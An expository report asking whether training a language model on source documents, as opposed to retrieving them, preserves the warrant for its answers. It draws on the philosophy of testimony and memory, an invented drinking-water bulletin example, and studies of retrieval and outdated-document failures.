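# Does training a model on retrieved sources preserve the warrant for its claims?

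## What changes when a model learns a source instead of looking it up

A language model produces text by repeatedly estimating which word, or piece of a word, should come next. Its answer to a factual question can draw on text in its input, such as a document that the user pasted in or a search tool fetched. It can also draw on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that then stay fixed from one question to the next. If developers train the model on a document, it may later give the same answer without that document in its input, but this doesn't settle whether anyone still has the same reason to accept the answer.

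Retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching documents when a question arrives. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a series of stages. Before any question arrives, the system splits a collection of documents into passages and indexes them. When a question comes in, a retriever scores the passages against it, either by matching words or by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Another step may reorder or trim the best candidates. The system then adds the remaining passages to the model's input with the question, and the model writes its answer. In newer "agentic" systems, the model also chooses whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. If a publisher replaces a document, the operator updates the collection, and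 the system can retrieve the new text for the next question.

When a model answers from its weights instead of looking up a source, it relies on what training changed in them. Training adjusts the weights to make the training text more probable, without saving a separate copy of the document. This changes which words the model tends to produce after others, and researchers call what it can answer this way its parametric knowledge. Most of this knowledge comes from initial training on an enormous body of text, but developers can add particular documents later, either by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) or by training an adapter, a small set of added weights, while the rest of the model stays fixed. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) call deliberately adding a document to the weights internalization. They count it as successful when the model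 behaves as if the document were still in its input. Their method builds on context distillation, which trains a model without the document to imitate the same model reading it.

### Why developers train documents into weights

Learning a source can take less memory than reading it. A model with a long document in its input has to hold intermediate results for the whole document in memory while it writes. Charakorn and colleagues hid a four-digit number in filler text and asked a small model for it. With 128,000 tokens (word pieces) in the input, the model needed more than 12 gigabytes of extra memory. With the text converted into an adapter, it needed less than 50 megabytes, but its recall of the number began to slip beyond about 40,000 tokens.

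Reading a source for each answer also costs money. *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (2026) puts the average cost of an answer at about 12 cents when whole documents go into the prompt and under half a cent when a retriever picks out passages, not counting the cost of running the retriever. Retrieval already avoids most of the cost of long prompts, so saving money is a weaker reason to replace retrieval with training than to replace long prompts with it. Retrieval also adds time. Tang and colleagues cite a system that took 0.35 seconds to answer a question directly, 3.08 seconds with one retrieval and 27.18 seconds with several rounds.

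*Inject, Align, Recover* (Kou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) mentions deployments where retrieval is not an option because no document store is available or privacy counts against using one. For instance, a model trained on a hospital's manual could answer questions about it on a machine with no outside connection, although anyone who copied the weights would also copy some of the manual. There is also no index to maintain and no retriever to fail. In *Data Quality over Capacity*, Figuerola Hurtado (2026) trained an adapter on 15 documents. The model with the adapter answered 84.2% of questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the same model using a keyword retriever instead. The scoring favored the adapter's short answers, so the true gap is probably smaller.

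Tang and colleagues point out that training requires access to the model's weights, costs more as the data grows and can damage abilities the model already had.

### Warrant and what can remove it

None of this affects whether the answers deserve acceptance. A claim's warrant, or justification, is the support that makes it reasonable to accept. A nurse has warrant for a dose read in a current drug manual but not for a guess, even a correct one. Some philosophers, including Alvin Plantinga, use "warrant" only for whatever turns a true belief into knowledge. The looser sense is enough here, and applying it to claims leaves open whether a language model believes anything.

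A belief can be true or warranted without being both. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* describes someone whose belief that the sky is blue is true but unwarranted because it rests on a horoscope. A physicist of the late 1700s had excellent warrant for believing Newton's physics, which Einstein later showed to be wrong. Someone who looks at a stopped clock at exactly three o'clock and concludes that it is three is reasonable and correct, but only by luck. A model's right answer can be lucky in the same way. A high score over many questions can't be mostly luck, but it doesn't show which answers had support.

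Philosophers disagree about what gives a belief warrant. Internalists require reasons that the believer can bring to mind, while externalists require a reliable origin, even if the believer cannot identify it. The dispute matters for a model trained on good sources because its answers may have a reliable origin that neither the model nor its user can identify.

A defeater is a reason that removes or weakens warrant. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Defeaters* (2021) opens with the example of a bowl labeled "sugar". The label is a good reason to expect sugar until someone stirs some into coffee and tastes salt. A rebutting defeater counts against the claim itself. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*, a woman takes a distant shape for a sheep, and then the owner of the field tells her that there are no sheep in it. An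 undercutting defeater counts against the support for a claim and leaves the claim undecided. For example, a factory visitor sees widgets that look red and then learns that red lamps are shining on them, so the widgets may or may not be red.

Provenance is where a claim came from, including its document, author and date. *PROV-Overview* (2013), from the web standards body W3C, defines it as information about the people, things and activities involved in producing a piece of data, which can help in judging the data's reliability. The text of a land deed with a registry stamp loses most of its provenance when someone retypes it into an email.

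Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days and it rains on about seventy of them, the forecaster is well calibrated. A hallucination is a fluent false answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. The differences between the dates show that the model had little basis for any of them, but a user who asked once would have seen only one plausible date.

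### An invented bulletin

This example is invented. In March 2025 a health agency publishes a bulletin that sets a provisional limit of 40 units for a contaminant in drinking water. In April a developer trains a model on the bulletin. In June the agency issues a notice lowering the limit to 25, and in September someone asks the model what the limit is.

If a retriever fetches the March bulletin, the reader can see who issued it, which is a reason to take the number seriously. The reader can also see that the bulletin is six months old and that the figure is marked "provisional", so it may have changed. A link leads to the agency's site, where the June notice is probably not hard to find. If the model instead answers "40 units" from its weights, the reader can't tell from the answer whether the figure came from the agency, a blogger's misquotation, or no document in particular.

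Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, makes a similar point about the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". The sentence has strong support when it comes from a calibrated laboratory test, with logs and standards that can expose a mistake, but weak support when a text-trained model produces it because such numbers fit the genre, even though it means the same thing in both cases. The model in the invented case falls between the two, since its 40 does come from the agency's work. Reynolds allows that training can pass on the effects of checking that people did beforehand. But a change in the world after training can't affect the output unless someone retrains the model or gives it new text.

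The June notice is a rebutting defeater for "40 units", but the September user hasn't seen it. Philosophers have argued over such cases, including one from Gilbert Harman in which you correctly believe that a friend is in Italy, but your unopened mail includes prank letters saying the friend is in San Francisco. On one view, such nearby evidence keeps you from knowing where your friend is, even though your belief is still reasonable. The user's belief about the limit is false in any case, but whether it is reasonable depends partly on how responsible people are for evidence they haven't looked at. A reader of the retrieved bulletin at least had a reason to look.

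The question of whether training preserves warrant involves three smaller questions. Does the content survive, so that the model still answers 40 where the bulletin had 40? Does the claim keep its standing as a provisional figure from a body with the authority to set it? And can the model or its user still trace the claim to its support by naming the bulletin and finding it?

A yes to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A model can reproduce the number correctly but drop the word "provisional", which presents an interim figure as final. It can name the right bulletin but get the number wrong, and a careful user will catch that error by checking the bulletin. Or it can answer "provisionally 40 units" without indicating where that came from. Preservationists hold that a belief justified when formed stays justified while memory keeps it, unless something defeats it. This gives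 them a reason to think that such an answer could remain justified even when the source is unavailable.

Efforts to help content survive may even work against its standing. Figuerola Hurtado's biggest gain, from 57.7% to 85.7% accuracy, came from shortening the answers in the training data to one to six words and removing trivia. By that standard, "40 units" is an ideal training answer. On a test that looks for those two words, an answer loses no marks for omitting the issuer, the date and the qualifier.

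### How retrieval fails

Keeping a document in view doesn't guarantee warrant either. The document may be wrong, in which case a faithful quotation of it will be wrong too, or it may be the wrong version. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". Both versions are almost equally similar to a question about the policy, so a retriever without information about time has no basis for choosing between them. The March bulletin and the June notice could easily be such a pair.

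Even when the right page is available, a model may not open it. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that had changed after the training cutoffs of the models they tested. Excluding questions it declined to answer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was right on 23.3% of open questions without search and 91.8% with a fixed set of search results. But when asked in August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, Luna ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and replied yes, citing the company's own site. Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1. Across the models tested on fixed results, answers were out of date 6.4% of the time when the model had opened no page and 1.3% when it had opened a page and cited it. Harder questions could explain that difference, but a direct test suggests that it depends on whether the model reads the page. On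 50 sports claims, gemma-4-31b endorsed the old fact 14 times when it had to find the page itself and never when the same page was already in its input.

A model can also follow a document too readily. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, gathered 317 real reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy. They gave models one outdated document alongside questions the models had already answered correctly from their weights. With no instruction to trust the document, 30% of the answers from a Llama model and 37% from a Qwen model (both open-weight) became wrong. In a separate test on 50 reversals, the models adjusted little when the old document stayed the same and only the supposed date of the question changed. When the text explicitly said when the old guidance had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases.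 For a model reading the March bulletin, a line such as "replaced in June" might therefore help much more than a date.

Models also commonly misread sources. In Figuerola Hurtado's test, a model given the right passage scored only 65.6%, though the scoring undercounted correct answers that were worded differently. The retriever ranked the right passage first only 53% of the time. Even a correct citation doesn't establish what an answer was based on, because, as Tang and colleagues note, a model may simply attach a source to something it could already answer.

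Retrieval can thus leave a user worse off than the model's memory would have, as it did in the cases that Ahmed and colleagues built. But with retrieval, a reader can inspect the source of a mistake. A reader who followed the PayPal citation would have found an old article and could have looked for a newer one. If the model had given the same wrong answer from its weights, the reader would have had no source to check.

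Several kinds of evidence bear on how much warrant a claim loses when a model learns it through training. Philosophical work on testimony and memory can clarify what a claim would need to stay warranted, but it can't measure how much warrant a given model has preserved. Training experiments can measure this because researchers choose the documents and can compare the model before and after training, though they usually use small models and artificial facts. Formal results show which errors to expect under stated assumptions, and calibration tests show whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Observations of released models come closest to ordinary use, but outsiders can seldom tell which documents a model learned from.

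## Whether a model can pass on the warrant of what it was told

Philosophers use "testimony" for anything people say or write that others come to believe as a result, including a stranger's directions and an astronomer's logbook as well as evidence in court. In the invented example of the drinking-water bulletin, the limit of 40 units passes from the health agency to the model during training, and from the model to a user in September. Theories of testimony state what must be true of a speaker and a listener for the listener to gain warrant. Philosophers developed these theories for people, so it isn't obvious which of the conditions a model could meet, or which ones matter.

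### What the listener needs

Reductionists, who trace their view to David Hume, hold that a listener needs positive reasons to think a speaker is reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains that these reasons can't ultimately rest on testimony. Global reductionists want reasons to think that people generally tell the truth, while local reductionists want reasons that concern this speaker on this occasion. Either demand can look too strict. A three-year-old has had little chance to check whether her parents are reliable, and a traveler knows almost nothing about the stranger who gives him directions to a hotel, yet both seem to learn from what they hear.

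Elizabeth Fricker objects to the global version, arguing that testimony is too mixed to have a single level of reliability. Friends are good sources on the music they like but often worse ones on politics. Chatbots' reliability also varies by topic, so a high average score on a test of general knowledge gives a user little reason to trust a model about a provisional limit from one bulletin.

Anti-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, hold that people may believe what others tell them unless they have a defeater, such as evidence that the speaker is lying. Critics reply that this permits gullibility. Jennifer Lackey imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook. It seems to be written in English and to describe tigers eating some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no evidence against this account, but believing it still seems irrational without some reason to think that alien notebooks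 are accurate.

Reductionists and anti-reductionists may largely agree about chatbots. Many users know that models produce fluent falsehoods, which gives them a reason to doubt an unsupported answer. An anti-reductionist would then also want something to offset that doubt, such as the model's good record on similar questions.

### Burge's argument for accepting what we are told

Tyler Burge's "Content Preservation" (1993) is an influential defense of the anti-reductionist position. Under Burge's Acceptance Principle, people may accept what someone presents as true if they understand it and have no stronger reason not to. Burge calls this right an entitlement. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, an entitlement is a warrant that people can have without being able to state or even understand it, as young children do when they trust their eyes.

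Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, reconstructs Burge's argument as follows. An intelligible assertion is a sign of a rational source. Rational sources have working perception, memory and reasoning, so most of their beliefs are true. An intelligible assertion is therefore a sign of truth, although other evidence can outweigh it. An obvious objection is that rational people sometimes lie. Burge answers that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of anyone's interests. Lying goes against this function even when it serves the liar's interests, so a listener who sees no special motive for lying may presume honesty.

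Graham accepts the principle but doubts that reasoning alone can establish it. Something can have a function and still perform it unreliably. A rabbit's danger detectors, for example, may give more false alarms than true ones. Much of what people tell each other also comes from perception, and Burge later gave up the claim that perception has to be reliable. If Graham is right, the reliability of testimony depends at least partly on how people happen to live and talk.

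Language models cast doubt on the argument's first step. A well-formed sentence about water limits used to be good evidence that a person had composed it and meant it. A defender of Burge could reply that rational people wrote the training text. That reply works when the model repeats something one of those people asserted, but a model can also combine pieces of several documents into a sentence that nobody presented as true.

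On Burge's view, a user who mistakes a chatbot's message for a person's may still be entitled to believe it. On Graham's reading, an entitlement requires an ability that is reliable in normal conditions, roughly those in which the ability developed. The entitlement can survive in abnormal conditions that the person has no reason to suspect, much as someone can reasonably believe a convincing illusion. But a user who knows that the message came from a model has reason to ask whether conditions are normal.

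The title "Content Preservation" refers to a comparison with memory. Someone working through a long proof relies on memory to keep earlier steps available. Malmgren, in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, quotes Burge's definition of a "purely preservative" process, which keeps a content and its justifying force available without adding to either. Graham (2018) explains in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori* that such a process can't create warrant, so any warrant it passes on depends on the original source. Burge at first held that testimony could pass on knowledge gained by pure reasoning without the senses contributing any of the support, but had abandoned that claim by 2011 because a listener also has to perceive the words.

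The definition is still a useful but demanding standard for training. Training changes the force of a claim if the model turns "provisionally 40" into "40", and changes its content if the model blends the bulletin with a blogger's misquotation. Preserving both may still not be enough, because philosophers of memory dispute whether a belief can keep its warrant once the evidence is gone.

### Lackey's creationist teacher

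On the transmission view, a listener can gain knowledge from a speaker's word only if the speaker has that knowledge. Some philosophers call principles of this kind counter-closure. Lackey compares the view to a bucket brigade, in which a person must have a full bucket to pass one on. If the view is correct and models know nothing, users can't gain knowledge from a model's word in the way they gain it from an informed speaker's.

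Lackey's best-known counterexample, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, is about a teacher named Stella. She has read the textbooks on evolution, but her creationist faith keeps her from believing them. She still tells her fourth-grade class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. The children believe her and, Lackey argues, come to know it. Stella doesn't know it, because knowing something requires believing it.

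Defenders of transmission have two main replies. Paul Faulkner suggests that the children get their knowledge from the scientists, not from Stella. This doesn't cover Peter Graham's variant, in which another creationist teacher, Mr. Jones, finds a fossil on a field trip. He works out from his study of the fossil record that the animal lived on that spot millions of years ago, and tells the class. Nobody knew this beforehand, so the class couldn't have got the knowledge from someone before him. Wright (2014), in *The Nature of Testimonial Justification*, replies that Jones still has justification available to him, because he has the evidence and could form a justified belief at any time by accepting what it supports. On this view, he passes that unused justification to the class.

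If Lackey is right about Stella, listeners can learn from a speaker who doesn't believe what she says, so they could also learn from a model that may believe nothing. Faulkner's reply would help a model too, since the agency did have grounds for the figure of 40. Wright's reply is harder to apply to a model. Jones has his notes and his understanding of fossils, and could explain why his claim is true. A model that produces "40 units" without any recoverable trace of the bulletin has no comparable evidence.

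The case leaves much open, though, because Stella has reasons for what she teaches. In Lackey's full version, Wright notes, she teaches evolution because she thinks the scientific evidence best supports it. She also uses textbooks that other people write, review and revise. If biologists changed their minds about *Homo erectus*, a new edition would probably reach her classroom, and she would teach the new account without believing it either. Suppose instead that she had memorized one edition thirty years ago, along with some creationist pamphlets, and now repeated whatever came to mind. Her pupils might still hear the truth about *Homo erectus*, but it's much less clear that they would know it. A model trained once on a mixed collection of documents is closer to this second Stella.

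In a case from Sanford Goldberg, which Wright also discusses, a writer named Frank pours away his leftover milk each morning but leaves the empty carton in the fridge until noon. One morning he forgets to pour it out. Mary sees the carton and tells her son Sonny that there is milk. She is right, but only by luck. Sonny's belief is more secure, because Frank is in the room and would have spoken up if the carton had been empty. Wright points out that this extra security comes from Frank, not from Mary's word. Similarly, a chatbot's answer may be safe to accept because an editor or a search tool would have caught a mistake, even though the model's weights contribute nothing to that safety.

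Another of Lackey's cases concerns defeaters. An eye doctor mistakenly tells Persia that her drops will make her vision unreliable for three hours. Her eyes are working normally, and she ignores the warning, sees a badger in the parking lot and tells her friend Fred about it. The warning removes her justification, but Fred hasn't heard it, and Lackey argues that he gains knowledge from her. The case doesn't help a model trained on both a claim and its retraction, even if the user has seen only the claim. The June notice is correct, so the claim is false, and nobody can know something false.

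### Whether a model testifies at all

Some philosophers deny that a model's output is testimony, because assertion seems to require deciding to say something, and perhaps believing it, and it's doubtful that models do either. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, thinks this objection is too easy to evade, because someone could call the output "quasi-assertion" and say that it informs people just as assertion does. Almotahari argues from cooperation instead. A cooperative speaker has "discursive respect", a disposition to give proper weight to what the listener wants from the conversation and to act on it. Within a shared activity, such respect calls for respect in return. Someone who walks away while a friend is mid-sentence owes the friend an explanation, but a user who closes the browser tab while a chatbot is answering owes it nothing. Almotahari concludes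 that present models lack discursive respect, so they can't speak cooperatively and therefore can't assert anything.

The browser tab example may show only that people can't wrong a model, and a model that can't be wronged could still be disposed to serve people's goals. Almotahari answers that no state could play the role of discursive respect without also creating an obligation to return it. Even if this is right, people might still learn from models, as Almotahari allows, the way they learn from a reliable clock or monkeys learn from one another's calls. Almotahari denies only that models inform people by giving their word.

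Models also seem to lack responsibility for what they say. On the assurance view of testimony, a speaker who tells someone something guarantees that it is true, and this guarantee is part of what justifies the listener in believing it. A text generator can't give this guarantee. Lackey's reply to the assurance view suggests that this may not matter much. If a friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open and Evelyn overhears, Evelyn has received no guarantee. But if she knows as much about your friend as you do, her belief seems as well supported as yours. Responsibility probably matters indirectly, because people who will have to answer for a mistake have a reason to check first.

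Other philosophers count machine output as assertion. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller, whom Almotahari quotes, ask why an airport announcement should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer makes the same one over the same loudspeaker. The comparison is fair for the airport computer, but a departure announcement is useful because it draws on flight information that staff keep up to date, and a model answering from its weights isn't connected to any information maintained in that way.

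Even if a model can't testify, we can also treat it as an instrument. Ernest Sosa regards even human testimony as an instrument that reveals what a speaker thinks. A thermometer gives warrant without asserting anything, if it is reliable for the job. Duede and Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, examine what kind of warrant a computer can give in mathematics. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four color theorem with a program that checked 1,834 graphs. Appel and Haken understood each kind of step the program took, so Duede and Davey, following Burge, regard it as carrying out the two mathematicians' own reasoning. They argue that a neural network that had never misclassified a graph would give only inductive support, because nobody could say how it reached its answers. Attaching a proof-checker that people understand would restore mathematical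 knowledge. For the water limit, the nearest equivalent to a proof-checker is looking up the current notice. In both cases the check provides support that doesn't depend on the reliability of the model's answer.

In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) accepts that models can reliably transmit information that people have already justified. But Hila reserves "knowledge" for people who understand the reasons or at least keep evaluating their sources, and worries that dependable answers will discourage both. An externalist would more readily credit a user who simply relies on a dependable model with knowledge.

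*The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a Virginia Tech thesis, recommends reasoning about AI systems as if they were human testifiers, without broadening the concept of testimony to include them. A user could then compare two chatbots as one compares two experts, by their records and their agreement with others. The approach is convenient, but it depends on how much chatbots and human experts have in common. A human expert who gave the old limit in April may have read the June notice by September, which a model with fixed weights can't do.

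### Reynolds on inherited and live correction

Reynolds proposes assessing the "arrangement", meaning the model together with any documents, tools, checkers or reviewers that can affect a given answer, without deciding whether models testify. In Goldberg's kitchen example, Frank would be part of the arrangement.

Reynolds distinguishes three ways an answer can relate to the facts and to the texts about them. Causal ancestry requires only that training text helped to shape the answer. Derivative answerability requires that the answer carry the effects of corrections people made by checking claims against the facts. If the agency's laboratory found a fault in its first measurement of the contaminant and changed a draft limit from 45 to 40, a model that answered 40 for that reason would inherit the correction. Propaganda also has causal ancestry, and its writers may revise it constantly, but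 they do so to please an audience or a party. Live answerability requires that the discovery of a new error can still change the answer. Training against a checker, such as a set of software tests, makes this possible, but only while the checker runs.

An arrangement has what Reynolds calls corrective control when it can detect a fresh error and repair it. This takes five conditions, which a model that searches the agency's website could meet as follows:

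1. Target access: the relevant change has to reach the arrangement, so the search must return the June notice.
2. Detectability: the arrangement has to register the mismatch between 40 and 25.
3. Independence of the check: the check can't simply repeat the original error, as a second model trained on the March bulletin might.
4. Attribution: the mismatch has to be specific enough to show what needs changing, here the limit and not the name of the contaminant.
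5. Effective uptake: the answer has to change to 25 in time to be of use.

All the conditions have to hold along one connected path. Reynolds describes a thermometer with a separate monitor that correctly reports when the readings drift. If everyone ignores the alerts, the first four conditions hold but nothing is corrected. Corrections can also be short-lived. A user who shows a chatbot the June notice can fix the answer for that conversation, but the next conversation starts from the same weights and lacks the correction unless the system has stored it.

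Reynolds predicts that training will preserve the general patterns of a field's writing more consistently than particulars such as quotations, identifiers and author lists. Some particulars will survive, but training has no general means of tying a claim to its record or of marking whether the record is still current. Retrieval should therefore be especially helpful for particulars. People need these to check a claim, but a model could sound like a competent toxicologist and still invent the bulletin's reference number. Researchers can test this prediction by asking models to cite sources from memory.

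Reynolds accepts that inheritance can be strong where text fully determines the facts. For example, a model trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board, which the moves determine completely. By contrast, no collection of documents from before April determines what the agency will announce in June.

The theory still needs evidence, since Reynolds reports no results from real systems. One of Reynolds's proposed experiments would compare a frozen record with a live route to the same source, with and without an update. But Reynolds concedes that a simpler theory, that systems answer better with more up-to-date information, predicts the same outcome.

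### Whether inherited correction amounts to warrant

If training text shaped an answer but the effects of checking did not survive, Reynolds calls the result "influence, not derivative answerability". Reynolds also distinguishes answerability from reliability, so inferring warrant from inherited correction requires a further argument.

Suppose two models both answer "40 units". One developer trained the first model on the bulletin, and another trained the second on a blog whose author had guessed the number. If the agency's evidence had supported a limit of 30, the bulletin would have given 30, and the first model presumably would have too. The second would still have answered 40. Because the first model's answer depends on the agency's evidence, there is good reason to think the model passes on more than influence.

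Suppose a third model trained on both documents and many copies of each, and it gives whichever figure occurred more often. It correctly answers 40, but it would have answered 60 if the blogger had guessed 60 and enough people had copied the guess. The agency's checking therefore has little to do with why the answer is correct. Inherited correction can support a claim only if something in the process favors checked claims over unchecked ones. Training itself might do this, or developers might do it by selecting documents.

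Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, reach a compatible conclusion about AI agents that treat another model's opinion as an observation. They define warrant as a chain from observations to a claim through accepted rules of inference, and argue that a generative step doesn't automatically preserve the chain, though they don't hold that it always destroys it. For training, this means that passing "40 units" through a model's weights adds no support for the figure, and that somebody has to show how much of the original support remains.

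An externalist could grant warrant to any answer from a process that is usually right, but it is hard to say which process produced a given answer. "Answering from weights" and "answering questions about water limits after training on agency bulletins" may both describe the same event, with very different error rates. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Reynolds proposes to fix the description in advance from the system's history and design, which at least prevents anyone from choosing a flattering one after seeing the results. An internalist would still want the user to have a reason to trust the answer, such as test results on similar questions.

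Warrant doesn't require live correction. A printed copy of the March bulletin can't reflect the June notice either, yet someone who read it in April had excellent warrant for "provisionally 40". The printed copy still shows the date, issuer and qualifier, which would prompt a September reader to look for something newer. A model that reliably supplied the same details from its weights would leave its user about as well placed as a reader of the printed copy. So losing provenance may damage warrant more than losing a live connection, at least for readers who are willing to check.

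A model therefore preserves warrant only if it keeps the claim with its qualifications and the checking behind the source is part of why it gives that answer. Even then, a user with an unanswered reason for doubt lacks warrant. Philosophical argument can establish these conditions, but not whether a particular model meets them. To find out, a researcher could change the figure in a source, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes with it. The researcher could then add many copies of an unreliable document with a different figure and see which figure the model gives.

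## What theories of memory say about beliefs whose evidence is gone

People forget where they learned most of what they know. Nearly everyone can name the capital of France, but few could say who told them or which book they read it in. If people lost their warrant for a claim whenever they forgot its source, they would have warrant for very little. A model's inability to name the health agency's bulletin therefore can't show by itself that its answer of "40 units" is unwarranted. But philosophers disagree about how forgetful people keep their warrant, and some of their explanations give much better support than others to the view that a model's claims are warranted too.

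### Forgotten evidence

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* describes someone who knows that an acquaintance is called Fred but can't recall whether Fred or a friend told them. The belief still seems justified, and the problem of forgotten evidence is to explain how. Philosophers usually credit Gilbert Harman with raising the problem, and Alvin Goldman later used it to argue against internalism. The problem is hardest for evidentialists, who hold that a belief is justified only if it fits the evidence a person has now.

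Dogramaci, in *Forget and Forgive*, recalls Harman's point that storing the evidence for every belief would clutter the mind, so people sensibly keep the belief and forget the evidence. A person's other knowledge usually doesn't make up for the lost evidence. McGrath (2007), in *Memory and epistemic conservatism*, describes being certain that Rome and Carthage fought three Punic Wars while knowing only a rough story of the wars, which would fit some other number almost as well. That story is weaker evidence for three wars than a forecast McGrath has just read is for rain later in the week, yet it seems reasonable to be surer about the wars.

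Suppose an engineer, Ana, reads the invented bulletin in March 2025 and comes to believe that the limit is provisionally 40 units. By May she has forgotten the bulletin but remembers the figure. She doesn't hear about the June notice, and in September she still believes the limit is 40. Her belief in May is true and seems as well supported as the one about Fred's name. By September it is false, but a false belief can be justified, and Ana has learned nothing since May that counts against it.

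Limits change more often than names do, though. Ana learned the limit in March, and by September she is assuming it still applies. McGrath notes that people often update remembered beliefs this way. Someone who remembers a park on the north side of town will assume it is still there. McGrath warns that such beliefs may need a different treatment from beliefs that stay fixed. They seem to need the extra assumption that things of this kind rarely change. That assumption is safe for a park but doubtful for a limit the agency marked "provisional".

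### Forgotten defeat

People also forget their reasons for doubt. Dogramaci's example is Joe, a coffee addict who comes to believe that coffee is healthy because he wants it to be true. He knows at the time that this is wishful thinking, but later he forgets how he formed the belief and keeps it. If the belief is now rational, Joe has laundered an irrational belief into a rational one by forgetting where it came from. If it is still irrational, he has no reason to revise it, because it looks to him like any of his other beliefs whose origins he has forgotten.

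Goldman, Thomas Senor and many others hold that forgetting can't improve a belief's justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* quotes a slogan for this position, "garbage in, garbage out". Senor also argues that since forgetting good evidence doesn't lower a belief's justification, forgetting a reason for doubt shouldn't raise it.

Richard Feldman replies that Joe, the forgetful person, has no reason to reject his belief or suspend judgment, so keeping it seems to be the only reasonable option. Jennifer Lackey denies the parity and points out that people who know they are careful have some reason to trust a belief of unknown origin. Dogramaci agrees with Lackey's verdict but finds this reason circular, because people can only judge how careful they have been by relying on memory.

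Dogramaci argues instead from the purpose of criticism. People call one another's beliefs irrational to make one another more reliable informants. Criticizing Joe's present belief can't achieve this, because he has no way to connect it with wishful thinking. Telling him where it came from would help, but that would be giving him information about its reliability. Dogramaci concludes that the belief is now rational, though still unreliable and not knowledge. The argument is useful because, by Dogramaci's count, nine authors on the two sides of the debate have presented their verdicts as simply intuitive.

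Training can lose a source's warning as easily as it loses the source. Suppose a model learned "40 units" from a blogger who added "but I'm only guessing", and repeats the number without the admission. By the "garbage in, garbage out" standard, the answer has no more support than the guess had. Dogramaci's defense of Joe doesn't fit this case well, because Joe has lost all record of his wishful thinking, while the developer may still have the blog post and could respond to criticism by removing it and retraining. Dogramaci could reply that the criticism applies to the training, not the answer. But someone deciding whether to drink the water needs a reliable answer, and Dogramaci grants that forgetting doesn't make a belief reliable.

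### Two theses with one name

Philosophers use "preservationism" for two different theses, which Frise (2016) separates in *Preservationism in the Epistemology of Memory*. In this report, the term has so far meant the thesis that memory keeps a belief's justification, but only prima facie, so a defeater can still remove it. Frise lists Burge, Goldman, Harman and Senor among the many supporters of this thesis.

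The other thesis, which Frise calls anti-generativism, is that memory can't create justification. All the support for a remembered belief must come from elsewhere, such as perception, reasoning or another person's word. Someone could accept either thesis and reject the other, because memory might preserve all the justification it receives and sometimes add more, or it might add none and slowly lose what it had.

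Lackey's main example against anti-generativism is a driver, Clifford, whose mind is on other things. When a friend later asks whether construction has begun on the freeway, Clifford recalls seeing it and only then forms the belief that it has begun. The belief is justified and seems to come from memory. Sven Bernecker replies that Clifford got his reason for the belief by seeing the construction during the drive, and that memory only let him use that reason.

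If preservationism is true, Ana's belief is justified in May and still justified in September, even though it is false by then. But preservationism covers only the belief she originally had grounds for, which is that the limit is *provisionally* 40. If she drops the qualifier, she has a new belief that the bulletin never supported, and the same is true of a model that answers "40" without the qualifier. According to anti-generativism, recalling the figure, however often, never gives Ana more support for it than the bulletin did. Likewise, if a model is asked the question ten times and answers "40" each time, that suggests it isn't picking numbers at random, but it adds nothing to the agency's evidence.

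### Reliability and the age of the source

Preservationists need to explain why keeping a belief should also keep its justification. Process reliabilists, who follow Goldman, tie justification to how often a process produces true beliefs. They count memory as reliable if it mostly yields true beliefs when given true ones. On their view, a belief that was justified when it entered such a memory stays justified.

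If Ana remembers figures well, she passes this test in May and again in September, because her memory hasn't got worse. A model passes at both times if the bulletin was a good source and training leaves the model able to reproduce the bulletin's figures accurately.

A calculation brings out what the conditional test omits. Consider many claims like the one in the bulletin. Let *a* be the chance that a source's claim is true when someone asks about it, *r* the chance that the model reproduces the claim, and *h* the chance that the model is right when it doesn't. Then:

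reliability = *ar* + *h*(1 − *r*)

With the made-up values *a* = 0.98, *r* = 0.80 and *h* = 0.10, the model reproduces a true claim 78.4% of the time and is right in some other way 2% of the time, so its reliability is 0.804. If the model stays the same while its sources age until only 70% of their claims are still true, its reliability falls to 0.56 + 0.02 = 0.58, though it gives the same answers in the same words. Better recall would help only a little, since a model that reproduced every claim would still be right just 70% of the time.

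The conditional test covers only cases in which the source's claim is true, which sets *a* to 1 and gives 0.82 both before and after the sources age. A reliabilist who assesses only the step from document to answer will therefore find nothing wrong in September, while one who assesses the whole route from the world to the answer will find that the error rate has risen from about 20% to 42%. The generality problem is the question of how to describe the process, and here the answer makes a large practical difference.

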